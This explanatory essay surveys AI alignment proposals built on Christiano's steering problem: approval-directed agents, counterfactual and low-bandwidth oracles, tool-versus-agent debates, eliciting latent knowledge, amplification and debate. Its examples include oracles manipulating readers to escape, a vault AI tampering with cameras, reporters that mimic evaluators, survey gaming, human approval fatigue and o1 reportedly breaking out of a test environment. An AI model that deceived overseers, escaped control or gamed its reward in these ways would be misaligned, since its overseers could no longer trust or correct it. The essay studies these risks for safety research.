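# Building aligned assistants from black-box AI capabilities: answerers, predictors and reward maximizers compared

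## What does it mean to build an assistant from a black box?

The steering problem is the question of how engineers who already had a machine with powerful cognitive abilities could turn it into something that helps people with what they actually want. Paul Christiano, who later led language model alignment at OpenAI, posed it in 2014. In *The steering problem*, an essay on Arbital, he supposed that programmers had human-level abilities available as black boxes, components whose inputs, outputs and promised performance they know but whose inner workings they don't. He asked whether they could use these to write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. In a later Arbital post, *The state of the steering problem*, he described the goal as a system "both efficient and aligned with human interests".

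Building an AI ability is a different problem from steering it. Researchers can define what it means to predict or plan well, and with unlimited computing power they could already write programs that do both. Nobody has a comparable definition of being as useful as possible, so more computing power would not let them write a program that does it. Christiano thought this gap could do real damage because growth, unlike usefulness, is easy to define. A company with human-level black boxes could probably build autonomous corporations that maximize growth. These corporations might spread across the world, pay people to protect them and campaign to change policy, until nobody could remove them even if they no longer served anyone's interests.

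Here, an aligned AI is one that is trying to do what its operator wants, a modest definition that Christiano gave in an interview with Filan (2021). He conceded that "trying" is shorthand, since a neural network may have nothing like separate beliefs and desires. The AI needs only a rough idea of what the operator wants, not a deep understanding of anyone's values. An aligned assistant must also stay open to checking and correction. Christiano added that it should be about as effective as any other AI, because people who accept a weaker one will lose out to competitors who do not. Some other safety researchers treat this requirement as less central.

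### An AI that runs a conference

Christiano's example is an AI whose job is to run an academic conference. Competent people do this every year, and he assumes the AI has all of their abilities. What should its builders tell it to do?

They could write down exactly what makes a conference good. Some criteria are easy to list, such as a strong programme, fair reviewing and rooms that fit the audience. But they would also have to specify the trade-offs, such as how much reviewing quality to give up to admit more students, or whether one famous speaker makes up for a broken schedule. People settle such questions case by case. Christiano judged that specifying all of this in advance would be slow at best and perhaps impossible.

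The builders can avoid the list by collecting records of successful organizers and having the AI do whatever those organizers would have done. The system can never do better than the people it copies, however capable the box inside it. Christiano argued that it will probably do worse unless somebody tells it which features of the organizers' behaviour matter and why. Predicting an expert can also be harder than doing the expert's job. If Alice acts on her guesses about what Bob would do, she may do worse than if she had used her own judgment, no matter how clever Bob is.

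The builders could instead survey the attendees and have the AI maximize their satisfaction. "But we'll get what we measure," Christiano wrote. A thorough evaluation, with long interviews and a second reading of the rejected papers, would make the conference much more expensive. A one-page form is cheap, but an AI can raise its score on it by spending the reviewing budget on dinner. The timing of the evaluation matters too. Christiano and Filan discussed an AI that writes a person's email. If the person rates each message before it goes out, they have to predict its effect, which an AI with experience of billions of messages may do much better. If they wait for the reply, or look back on the friendship after three years, they can judge with hindsight, but the AI has had more opportunity to influence the evidence they see.

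### Hugh, the imaginary benchmark

Delegation is much easier when the other person cares about the outcome. Christiano compares black boxes to such a person, whom he calls Hugh. A box is "Hugh-level" if it does its task at least as well as Hugh would with a reasonably powerful computer, though the exact condition depends on the task.

A box that answers questions is Hugh-level if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's. Christiano made this more precise in Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, requiring that there be no distribution over questions on which we would expect the human to be right more often than the box. The box may still get a question wrong that Hugh would have got right, as long as nobody could have pointed to a pattern of such errors beforehand. A learner, which is given labelled examples and predicts the next label, is Hugh-level if its prediction is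 on average at least as good as Hugh's after any sequence of examples. A reward maximizer is Hugh-level if, after any sequence of observations, its expected performance from then on is as good as his.

Christiano defines a program's usefulness by comparing it with Hugh, so nobody has to say what a good conference is. Let H be a black box that simulates Hugh, or that consults him while he works remotely, and suppose it takes as long to run as the other boxes. A program P is as useful as Hugh for some goal X if people can efficiently convert every project that uses H to accomplish X into one that uses P instead. The new project must not take much more time, computation, human labour or other resources, or have significant extra side effects.

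Suppose a conference committee runs forty copies of H, thirty to review papers and ten to deal with speakers and hotels. If P passes the test, the committee can replace every H with P and get about as good a conference for about the same money. If every copy of P needs a person to double-check its work, P fails because the committee needs more human labour.

"Well-motivated" is the least precise part of the definition. Christiano suggested either relying on our intuitive sense of what it means to be motivated to help the user's project succeed, or requiring the program to match Hugh no matter which human Hugh is. The benchmark also stops working once the black boxes are better than any human. For that case, he asked for a system that works towards its owner's interests and is nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system anyone could build from the same abilities.

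### The four primitives

A capability primitive is a basic ability that engineers use as a building block. A reduction is a recipe for building an aligned assistant out of a primitive. The term comes from computer science, where a programmer solves one problem by calling a solver for another. Reductions are attractive because they guarantee that the assistant works as specified if the primitive does. Four primitives cover most of the proposals.

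A natural-language answerer takes questions in ordinary language. A formal answerer takes them in mathematical notation and returns either a probability or a proof; Christiano called the version that returns probabilities a "math intuition module". A predictor gives probabilities for what comes next in a sequence. The familiar example is the base model, a language model that has completed only its first phase of training. It gives probabilities for the next token, a word or fragment of a word. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it as a predictive model of its training text. It also fits Christiano's description of a learner if the text so far counts as the example and the next token as its label. A reward maximizer chooses actions to get the highest numerical reward it can.

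| Primitive | Sample input | Sample output (numbers for illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language answerer | "Will a third party win the US presidency in 2016?" | 0.01 |
| Formal answerer | The code of a program and the statement that it outputs 1 | 0.8, or a proof of the statement |
| Predictor | "What is 347 × 28?" and a worked solution up to the last equals sign | Probabilities for the next token, with most of the weight on the start of 9,716 |
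| Reward maximizer | The conference inbox and the rewards from earlier conferences | An action, such as booking the larger hall |

Christiano himself thought the answerer the easiest of these to steer and the reward maximizer the hardest.

Christiano also considered an extreme box that runs any algorithm in a single time step. It is at least Hugh-level at every precisely stated task, yet he could not see how to solve the steering problem with it. In the conference example, the box could go through every possible programme and budget in an instant, but somebody would still have to write the function that ranks them, which was the original difficulty. He also did not know how to use unlimited computation to get around this by learning human concepts from data.

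### What a contract guarantees

A box's contract is the stated promise about its performance. The Hugh-level conditions are contracts, and a reduction is only as good as the contract it relies on. Learning theory has two main kinds of contract for boxes that learn from data. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi contrasts them in a 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019).

The batch guarantee applies to the traditional setup, where a learner is trained on one set of data and tested on another. If all the data are drawn independently from one fixed, unknown distribution, the trained predictor's expected loss on new draws is guaranteed to be close to that of the best predictor in some reference class. An AI trained on a random sample of past conferences would have this guarantee for more conferences of the same sort. The guarantee would no longer hold if a pandemic moved every meeting online.

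Under the online guarantee, the learner is trained and tested at the same time. It makes a prediction, gets feedback, updates and moves on to the next case. The guarantee holds however the cases are chosen, even if an adversary picks them. Since no fixed distribution is assumed, expected loss is undefined, so performance is measured by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best strategy in a chosen comparison class. If a learner makes 130 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and the best fixed rule in the class would have made 100, its regret is 30, or 0.03 per round. A good online guarantee is that regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The choice of class matters because low regret against bad strategies can still mean poor predictions.

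In Arbital's *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, Christiano gave reward maximizers an online contract. The learner goes through a series of episodes, each ending in a reward, and is "competitive with" a human if it earns almost as much total reward as the human's way of acting would have earned in the same episodes. The shortfall, called regret, measures how much training the learner needs to reach human level.

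The online contract still holds after a change in circumstances that would void the batch contract, because the learner keeps updating. But the learner needs steady feedback, and the feedback may be patchy. Cesa-Bianchi mentions the spam filter, which receives feedback from its user only on the email it lets through. The answerer's contract is more demanding than either, since it covers questions whose answers nobody knows and on which nobody could give feedback.

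Both learning guarantees also concern averages and totals. Christiano asked Filan to imagine a system that behaves well except that it starts killing people in one of every quadrillion decisions. Its average record would be excellent, so he separates low-stakes work, where operators can train the system on each mistake before much harm is done, from settings where a single decision can be catastrophic. A regret bound offers very little reassurance about an assistant that controls weapons, though it is reassuring about one that sometimes double-books a lecture hall.

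### Why people cannot approve every step

Letting the machines propose and having people decide would avoid most of this. Christiano accepted that as the right answer while AI systems remain fairly limited, but argued that it would stop working as they grow in number, speed and skill. In his example, a million humans oversee a billion machines, so each person has a thousand to watch. If every machine made only one decision a minute, the person would have 0.06 seconds for each decision. Some decisions, such as how to handle an individual web search, cannot wait for a person. Others are too hard for the overseer, who is like a physics undergraduate in charge of a team of world-class physicists.

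The problem is worst for decisions about how to think. Before a machine can propose a conference budget, it has to choose what to look up, which options to compare and how much computation to use on each. If a person must approve all these choices, the system is less useful than a box that outputs good plans. Unless firms agree to keep the approvals, those that drop them will tend to outcompete those that don't.

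Of these difficulties, the number of actions to oversee may cause trouble first. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the central difficulty is a large number of actions, any one of which a human could eventually understand, but only by spending a prohibitive amount of time. Recent evidence fits this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6% of them caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

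Anthropic had a product change to justify, and the testers had none of their own work at risk, so the exact figures may not apply to people protecting their own projects. The decline over a session is still hard to explain except by habit. The company also found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of single commands. People evidently use judgment when the decisions are few and large, which suggests having them review those decisions and leaving the small steps to an automated check whose performance doesn't decline over a session.

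### Will real abilities look like boxes?

Christiano expected readers to object that nobody will ever be given a black box with a precise specification. An optimist might say that real capabilities will be richer than the black boxes and so easier to use well, in which case the steering problem will go away on its own. A pessimist might expect them to be messier and less reliable, so that solutions designed for well-specified black boxes will not transfer.

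To the optimists he replied that the problem is already hard for simple, precisely stated abilities, and may well stay hard for the abilities that AI systems eventually have. One can easily imagine building a human-level predictor without learning much about how to make useful systems. He agreed with the pessimists that many solutions will turn out not to apply and that all of them will be incomplete. But he thought it a much larger leap to say that ideas for reliable components will have no bearing on unreliable ones. Researchers can start with the precisely stated problem and then weaken its guarantees step by step, guided by what AI developers actually build.

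Christiano has been right about predictors, at least. Developers do build very strong next-token predictors, though Marks and colleagues observe that they "don't ultimately want predictive models". Developers train these models because accurate prediction requires knowledge and reasoning, and must then separately turn the result into an assistant. The pessimists have a point, however, because a developer who owns a base model can keep training it, which no one can do to a black box. When Christiano reposted an abridged version of *The Steering Problem* in 2018, a note at the end said his later posts had superseded most of the original. One reader complained that those posts were about training a safe system from scratch, whereas the essay starts from a system that already exists.

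## How could a box that answers plain-language questions act as an assistant?

A natural-language answerer only gives answers, so an assistant also needs an ordinary program that asks the questions and acts on the replies. In 2014 Christiano described one in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. The program keeps a description of the current situation and runs a loop:

1. List the available actions.
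2. For each action, ask the box how the user would rate it from 0 to 1, supposing that the user understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.
3. Take the action with the highest expected rating.
4. Add the action and its result to the description, and start again.

Christiano calls this approval-directed action. The record-keeping in the last step comes from his Arbital post on question-answering, where the program also asks the box how to update its notes.

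The box estimates what rating the user would give, so the user doesn't have to rate anything and one person can oversee many such programs at once. The imagined user can also have things the real one lacks, such as a team of assistants, a powerful computer or hindsight.

Three possible actions are easy to list, but there are too many possible emails to list them all. Christiano proposes letting the program make only yes-or-no choices, since a long enough series of them can spell out any message. At eight bits per character, a 300-character email takes 2,400 choices, with one question for each.

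### Approving an action and predicting an outcome

Suppose forty papers still lack a third review a week before a conference has to announce its decisions. The program has three options. The numbers here are invented.

| Option | Probability that the chair would approve of it most | Probability that every paper gets a third review |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the deadline by four days and tell the authors | 0.62 | 0.80 |
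| Pass the late papers to spare reviewers | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Threaten to publish the names of late reviewers | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The program sends the emails, records that 31 of the reviews have arrived, and asks the box what to do about the other nine. It extends the deadline if it asks which option the chair would approve of most, but sends the threat if it asks which option is most likely to produce the reviews.

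The builders could ask about a better outcome instead, such as the best conference all things considered. A box that understands English well would probably treat the reviewers' fury as a reason not to make the threat. Christiano still preferred to ask about actions, because the overseer then only has to rate the next step. Judging outcomes directly requires an overseer who can, at least in principle, evaluate everything that follows from a decision, which in the extreme case means the whole future of the universe.

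He also expected mistakes to do less damage. A program with a slightly wrong goal works against its user and has a reason to hide the error, because the user would correct it. If instead the imagined chair is apathetic and rates everything superficially, the program does careless work, and somebody soon notices.

However, the program takes an action only if it looks good to the imagined user, so an approval-directed chess program may pass over good moves when its owner cannot see why they are good. Christiano suggested applying the approval question to much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next. A person with hours to think could judge each of these decisions well, and together they might produce better chess than the person could play. He was only "cautiously optimistic" that, without an extremely powerful overseer, approval-directed programs would be as useful as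 goal-directed ones.

Asking which action the user would like most can also go wrong, because the answer ignores how bad the other possibilities are. In Christiano's example, a program must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that the user knows whether the bridge will hold. If the user rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the program crosses. The user should instead rate risky behaviour badly unless the program knew it was safe, or give ratings that reflect the stakes. If a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse 0 and a detour, for example, 0.995, the program takes the detour. The loop therefore uses ratings, and the probabilities in the conference table are a simplification.

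### What ordinary language buys

A natural-language box lets a builder use terms that nobody has formally defined, such as "the user", "understood the situation" and "how good". A builder who wants the program to avoid harm can use the word "harm" in a question. A builder who wants a wiser overseer can describe that overseer, for example as the chair with advice from three former chairs. With a formal answerer, the builder would first have to define the chair's considered judgment in mathematical notation.

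In Arbital's statement of the steering problem, Christiano wrote that programs able to use human concepts in this way would greatly simplify the problem and perhaps solve it. He meant more than fluency, which a reward maximizer might also have, because understanding English helps it work out what its employer will reward. But the maximizer uses that understanding only to pursue reward, and a builder cannot draw on it separately to specify a goal or an instruction.

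Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. "The user" may be a committee whose members disagree. "A few hours of thought" could mean a quiet afternoon or one spent on the phone with an angry sponsor. The rating may also depend on how the program describes the action, since a chair who would reject "threaten the late reviewers" might accept "increase transparency about review times". Christiano expected real systems to share some of our concepts but not others, with varying reliability.

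Christiano was more worried about what long reflection does to people. Someone who thinks for a very long time, or realizes that they are in a thought experiment, may change their priorities or decide that they live in a simulation. He therefore suggested a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. Builders can also test a short period, unlike a deliberation that lasts for centuries, by giving the real chair an afternoon and comparing the ratings. In Arbital's review of the steering problem, Christiano called his solution for a box that answers precisely posed questions a reasonable candidate, but hard to test and dependent on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations.

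Even a perfect prediction of the chair's ratings includes the chair's mistakes, so a program that searches thousands of actions for the highest rating will tend to find ones the chair overrates. Christiano's remedy is to make the search approval-directed too, so that the program takes each reasoning step because the user would approve of it. This discourages the program from looking for actions the user would overrate, since the user probably wouldn't approve of that search.

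Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, was less confident about the predictions themselves. As Christiano reports in a comment on Arbital, Yudkowsky objected that a system trained to predict people might learn that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, for some notion of utility that isn't theirs. It might then kill its users. A box that did this would break its contract, since any human could have told it that the users would disapprove. So the objection is mainly a reason to doubt that training will produce a box that meets the contract.

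### How an answer can change the world

Researchers had for years studied oracles, AIs that can only answer questions, as a way to contain a dangerous AI. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that a safe oracle must be easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. The approval loop should keep this advantage, because the question supplies the values by naming the user.

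Armstrong did not consider oracles safe, however, because the people who read their answers can act on them. He cited experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and tried to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. The gatekeepers stood to win $10 if they refused, yet three out of five let him out. Five games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they are a reason not to assume that a text channel is harmless. Armstrong also worried that an economy might come to depend so heavily on an oracle that nobody would dare switch it off.

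An oracle can give self-fulfilling answers even if its only aim is accuracy, whereas manipulation requires some other aim. If a trusted oracle predicts that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money there and the bank survives. Either answer would be accurate, so a contract that requires only accuracy doesn't determine which one people will get.

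### Two designs for a safer oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to deal with both problems in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They deliberately assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent reward maximizer that gets its highest reward by escaping and can always find a message that would persuade people to release it.

Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the question is how much profit a company will make. Most of the time, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero, shuts it down and only then shows people the answer. Occasionally, at random, it erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automated system waits for the real profit and scores the hidden answer against it. The reward is

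R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true profit, o is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². On average, this rule gives the highest score to an oracle that reports the expected value of F. Since only erasures count, the best answer is the profit to expect if nobody reads the prediction. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because whenever there are readers the reward is zero.

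Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network as the oracle and 26 fictional companies. When they erased the network's prediction, each company made a fixed profit, from 0 to 25. When people saw the prediction, the company made 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the prediction. A company with a fixed profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but stayed well above zero on published ones. Under the same profit rule, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would predict 10.5 for this company, and the company would then make 10.5.

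So the counterfactual oracle gives up accuracy about the world in which people read its answers. It can also answer only questions that an automated system can score later. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be prepared to run the trial after an erasure. They must not ask a second oracle instead of running the trial, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second's answer.

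The low-bandwidth oracle is a simpler design that can choose only from a short list of answers its builders believe to be safe, in the extreme case just yes and no. People read every answer, act on it and give the reward once they see how things turn out. If the oracle picks one of n companies and its shares rank r-th, the reward could be (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. People can use this design even when they cannot state in advance what they want. For example, they might fund both the research project that the oracle picks and a random one, then base the reward on how much better they think the oracle's choice did.

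This oracle gives less detailed answers, and its predictions can still be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer does not depend on whether the oracle responds. Builders also cannot safely recover the detail by combining oracles. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits and want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. If they ask two oracles for half the answer each and cannot score the halves separately, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

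The counterfactual design suits the approval loop quite well. After an erasure, the program could leave the decision to the real chair, whose ratings would also provide the score. With one erasure per thousand decisions, a program making a hundred decisions a day would need an afternoon of the chair's time about every ten days. The low-bandwidth design suits the approval loop badly. An email takes 2,400 yes-or-no answers, and it could be harmful even if each answer is harmless. Nobody can score the separate answers before the email is finished.

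### Do tools stay tools?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that fears of this kind overlooked a safer sort of machine. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, which was part of his criticism of the Singularity Institute (later called MIRI). His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. He called a machine a tool if it calculates which action would maximize some quantity and then summarizes the calculation for a person, and an agent if it does the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, because it isn't instructed to maximize anything through its summary. He thought we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

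Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* classed such systems as planning oracles. He argued that they would be hard to build and that it was not obvious that developers would choose to build them. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if people ask a tool for the best plan with the resources they have, that plan may be to let the AI run things, because the AI is one of those resources.

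The writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest case against Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument is that users want things done and that people slow machines down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, human judgment helped at first, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

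Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An AI that has learned to choose actions can choose which data to study and how long to work on a hard question. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, but it had to play against itself to become superhuman. An agent can also match any tool by only communicating, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Branwen also used Google Maps as an argument against Karnofsky, because so many drivers follow its routes that it changes the traffic.

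Branwen was right about what developers would build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies are trying to make their models agentic because their users want it and it makes business sense. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, can run commands after an automated check, without waiting for its user's approval. Such agents run a loop much like Christiano's, in which a language model proposes a command, and a program executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads in the next round. But the basic loop has no separate question about what the user would approve of. Developers mostly rely on training to make the model propose suitable commands, and an automated check for dangerous ones only partly replaces that question.

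The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models got much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, which is how Branwen expected tools to learn. But he noticed that GPT-3, an early model trained only in this way, could imitate agents well, so a developer who trains a pure predictor may get some agency without intending to.

Karnofsky's optimism has held up better on how these systems interpret requests. A standard warning described a machine told to fill a cauldron that floods the room, because more water makes it more certain that the cauldron is full. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a discussion eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, one commenter pointed out that language models mostly interpret such requests with common sense. They also suggested that aligning an agent built on a language model was, with some caveats, about as hard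 as stating the intent in plain English.

Those caveats matter when a model knows what its users want and goes too far to provide it. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A program that asked only which action would get the tests working might well have chosen to break out, while one that asked what the testers would approve of would more likely have reported the fault and waited.

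## How can people check answers they could not have found themselves?

The approval loop can't work well unless the answers it acts on are good. A builder can train and test a box on questions with known answers, but the loop is meant for questions whose answers the overseer doesn't know. The box may behave differently on those, a risk called the generalization gap. For example, a box trained on human labels may learn to report what the labellers would say rather than the truth.

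### A diamond that may not be there

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a vault that guards a diamond. The AI that runs the vault considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

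The prediction model must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal computation, since it correctly predicted what the camera would show afterwards. So the builders add a reporter, which uses that computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to see. They hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully in cases that people can't follow.

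Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A direct translator puts what the prediction model has worked out into human terms. For example, if the model keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in a robber's pack. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video. The two agree as long as people can tell what happened. When the AI finds a way to fool the camera, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Nothing in the training data favours the translator, and if the labellers ever make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

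Extra cameras help until the AI finds a plan that fools them all. Christiano and colleagues also thought it needlessly dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

The reporter in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" reads the model's internal state, which is impossible with only black-box access, but any answerer trained on human labels has the same ambiguity. Suppose the approval loop asks how a conference chair would rate an action if they understood the situation, and the model has inferred that one of the reviews is forged. A direct translator would predict the rating of a chair who knew about the forgery, while a human simulator would predict the rating of a chair who had seen only the usual paperwork.

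In its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center gave an honourable mention to a contest strategy that uses pairs of worlds. The camera shows the same thing in both worlds, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ. This penalizes the simple simulator, but a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers in a way unrelated to the diamond.

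In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training a model on an evaluator's judgments can produce a model that predicts those judgments instead of reporting the truth. Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model can fit the labels equally well by learning which code is correct or by learning what the engineer would say. These differ on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor any one of the models that perform equally well in training, it may produce a model that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally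 simulates the evaluator.

The first result shows that a simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Builders might still avoid one by improving the evaluator until it makes no mistakes on the questions that matter, which is the aim of iterated amplification and debate. Or training may tend to find the honest model rather than the simulator, which is the hope behind weak-to-strong generalization.

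### Splitting the question

Iterated amplification gives an overseer a team of AI assistants and then trains a new AI to do what the whole team did. The researcher Beth Barnes described the procedure in an interview with Filan:

1. A model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks.
2. The person takes a harder question, splits it into small ones, passes these to copies of the model and combines the replies.
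3. A new model learns to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the last two steps with copies of the new model and harder questions.

Suppose a person wants to know whether the long proof in a conference paper is correct. They might ask ten copies of the model to check one lemma each, then combine the replies into a verdict. If every question splits into ten, the model after five rounds stands in for a tree with 100,000 small questions at the bottom. Answering those at fifteen minutes each would take one person 25,000 hours, but the person still has only ten replies to read for any one question.

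The method assumes that people can split hard questions into parts they can judge, and that errors don't build up. If a conclusion depends on a hundred separate answers and each has a 99% chance of being right, all hundred are right only 37% of the time. The person therefore needs redundancy, such as several copies of the AI checking the same lemma.

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested amplification in 2018 on five algorithmic tasks, with a short program in place of the person. One task was to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. The program had the model work out where the item would be after half the repetitions, then where it would end up after the same number again. The model learned the tasks although nobody gave it the answers to the full problems. Most human questions don't split into smaller ones as cleanly as these tasks do.

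In 2021 OpenAI used a similar idea to summarize whole books. A model summarized short sections and then summarized the summaries. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the results as highly as a typical human summary. A plot often depends on connections between distant chapters, which may be why so few did well. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still calls it an open question which tasks people can usefully split.

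Yudkowsky found the idea exciting but explained in 2018 why he thought it would fail. One reason was that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. In his example, each worker in the tree has one day, long enough to learn some algebra, and the whole tree has to invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If no worker understands the method, none can tell whether the tree is using it for good or ill. He called this a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding them.

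His other reason was that amplification needs an aligned system to start with. Its safety comes from imitating a decent, sensible person, and imitating someone can be harder than doing their job, as Christiano had noted about experts. A model that could imitate a person exactly would already be extremely powerful. Builders who knew how to make it do so faithfully could probably have aligned a powerful AI directly. If they settle for a rough imitation, they can't be sure it has kept the person's good intentions.

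Christiano replied that he didn't rely on exact imitation. He wanted to start with a weak model that might make plenty of mistakes but didn't pursue harmful goals, and then to keep such goals from arising in each later round. A team of copies of the previous model would oversee each new one. The team would be slightly smarter than the new model and have some insight into how it thinks, so no round would require a large leap of trust. He agreed that this depended on two unsolved problems, how an overseer can detect harmful side effects hidden in a model's output and how to stop a model from failing disastrously on unusual inputs. He thought that he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about how far people can split up intellectual work, and he wanted experiments to settle it.

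The starting point now looks less demanding than Yudkowsky feared, because language models gave sensible answers to small questions long before anyone had reason to think they could outwit their builders. But nobody has shown that a very large tree of such answers stays trustworthy. Christiano was also counting on insight into how the model reaches its answers, which someone with only black-box access can't get.

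### Making copies argue

Nobody needs to check all 100,000 answers if someone can point to the one that is wrong. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. Two copies of a model defend competing answers and criticize each other's arguments. A judge picks the winner, which gets the reward. The argument follows a single path through the tree, so the judge only has to understand the point where it ends.

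*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second AI disputes a step that relies on an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle this by checking which version is installed, without reading the rest of the code.

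Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for the flaw, and on the judge recognizing the flaw when the opponent points it out. In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters chose the pixels. Later experiments used questions about a passage that the debaters could read and the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters supplying evidence rather than from judges getting better at checking an argument.

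In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 non-experts. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs but didn't make people reliable overseers. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one side and answered the judge's questions (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When language models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance.

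Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps AI judges. In their version, one AI proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. They compared this with letting the proposer argue alone. The judge's score, out of 100, averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Change in judge's score with debate |
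|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Being much better at solving the problems was not enough, since debate did not help the second pair, which has a wider gap in solving ability than the first. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, once a critic had spoken, judges checked much less and treated its objection as evidence in itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a builder could test for both conditions with little effort before relying on debate. A single critique gave almost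 all of the benefit, so the builder may not need a long exchange.

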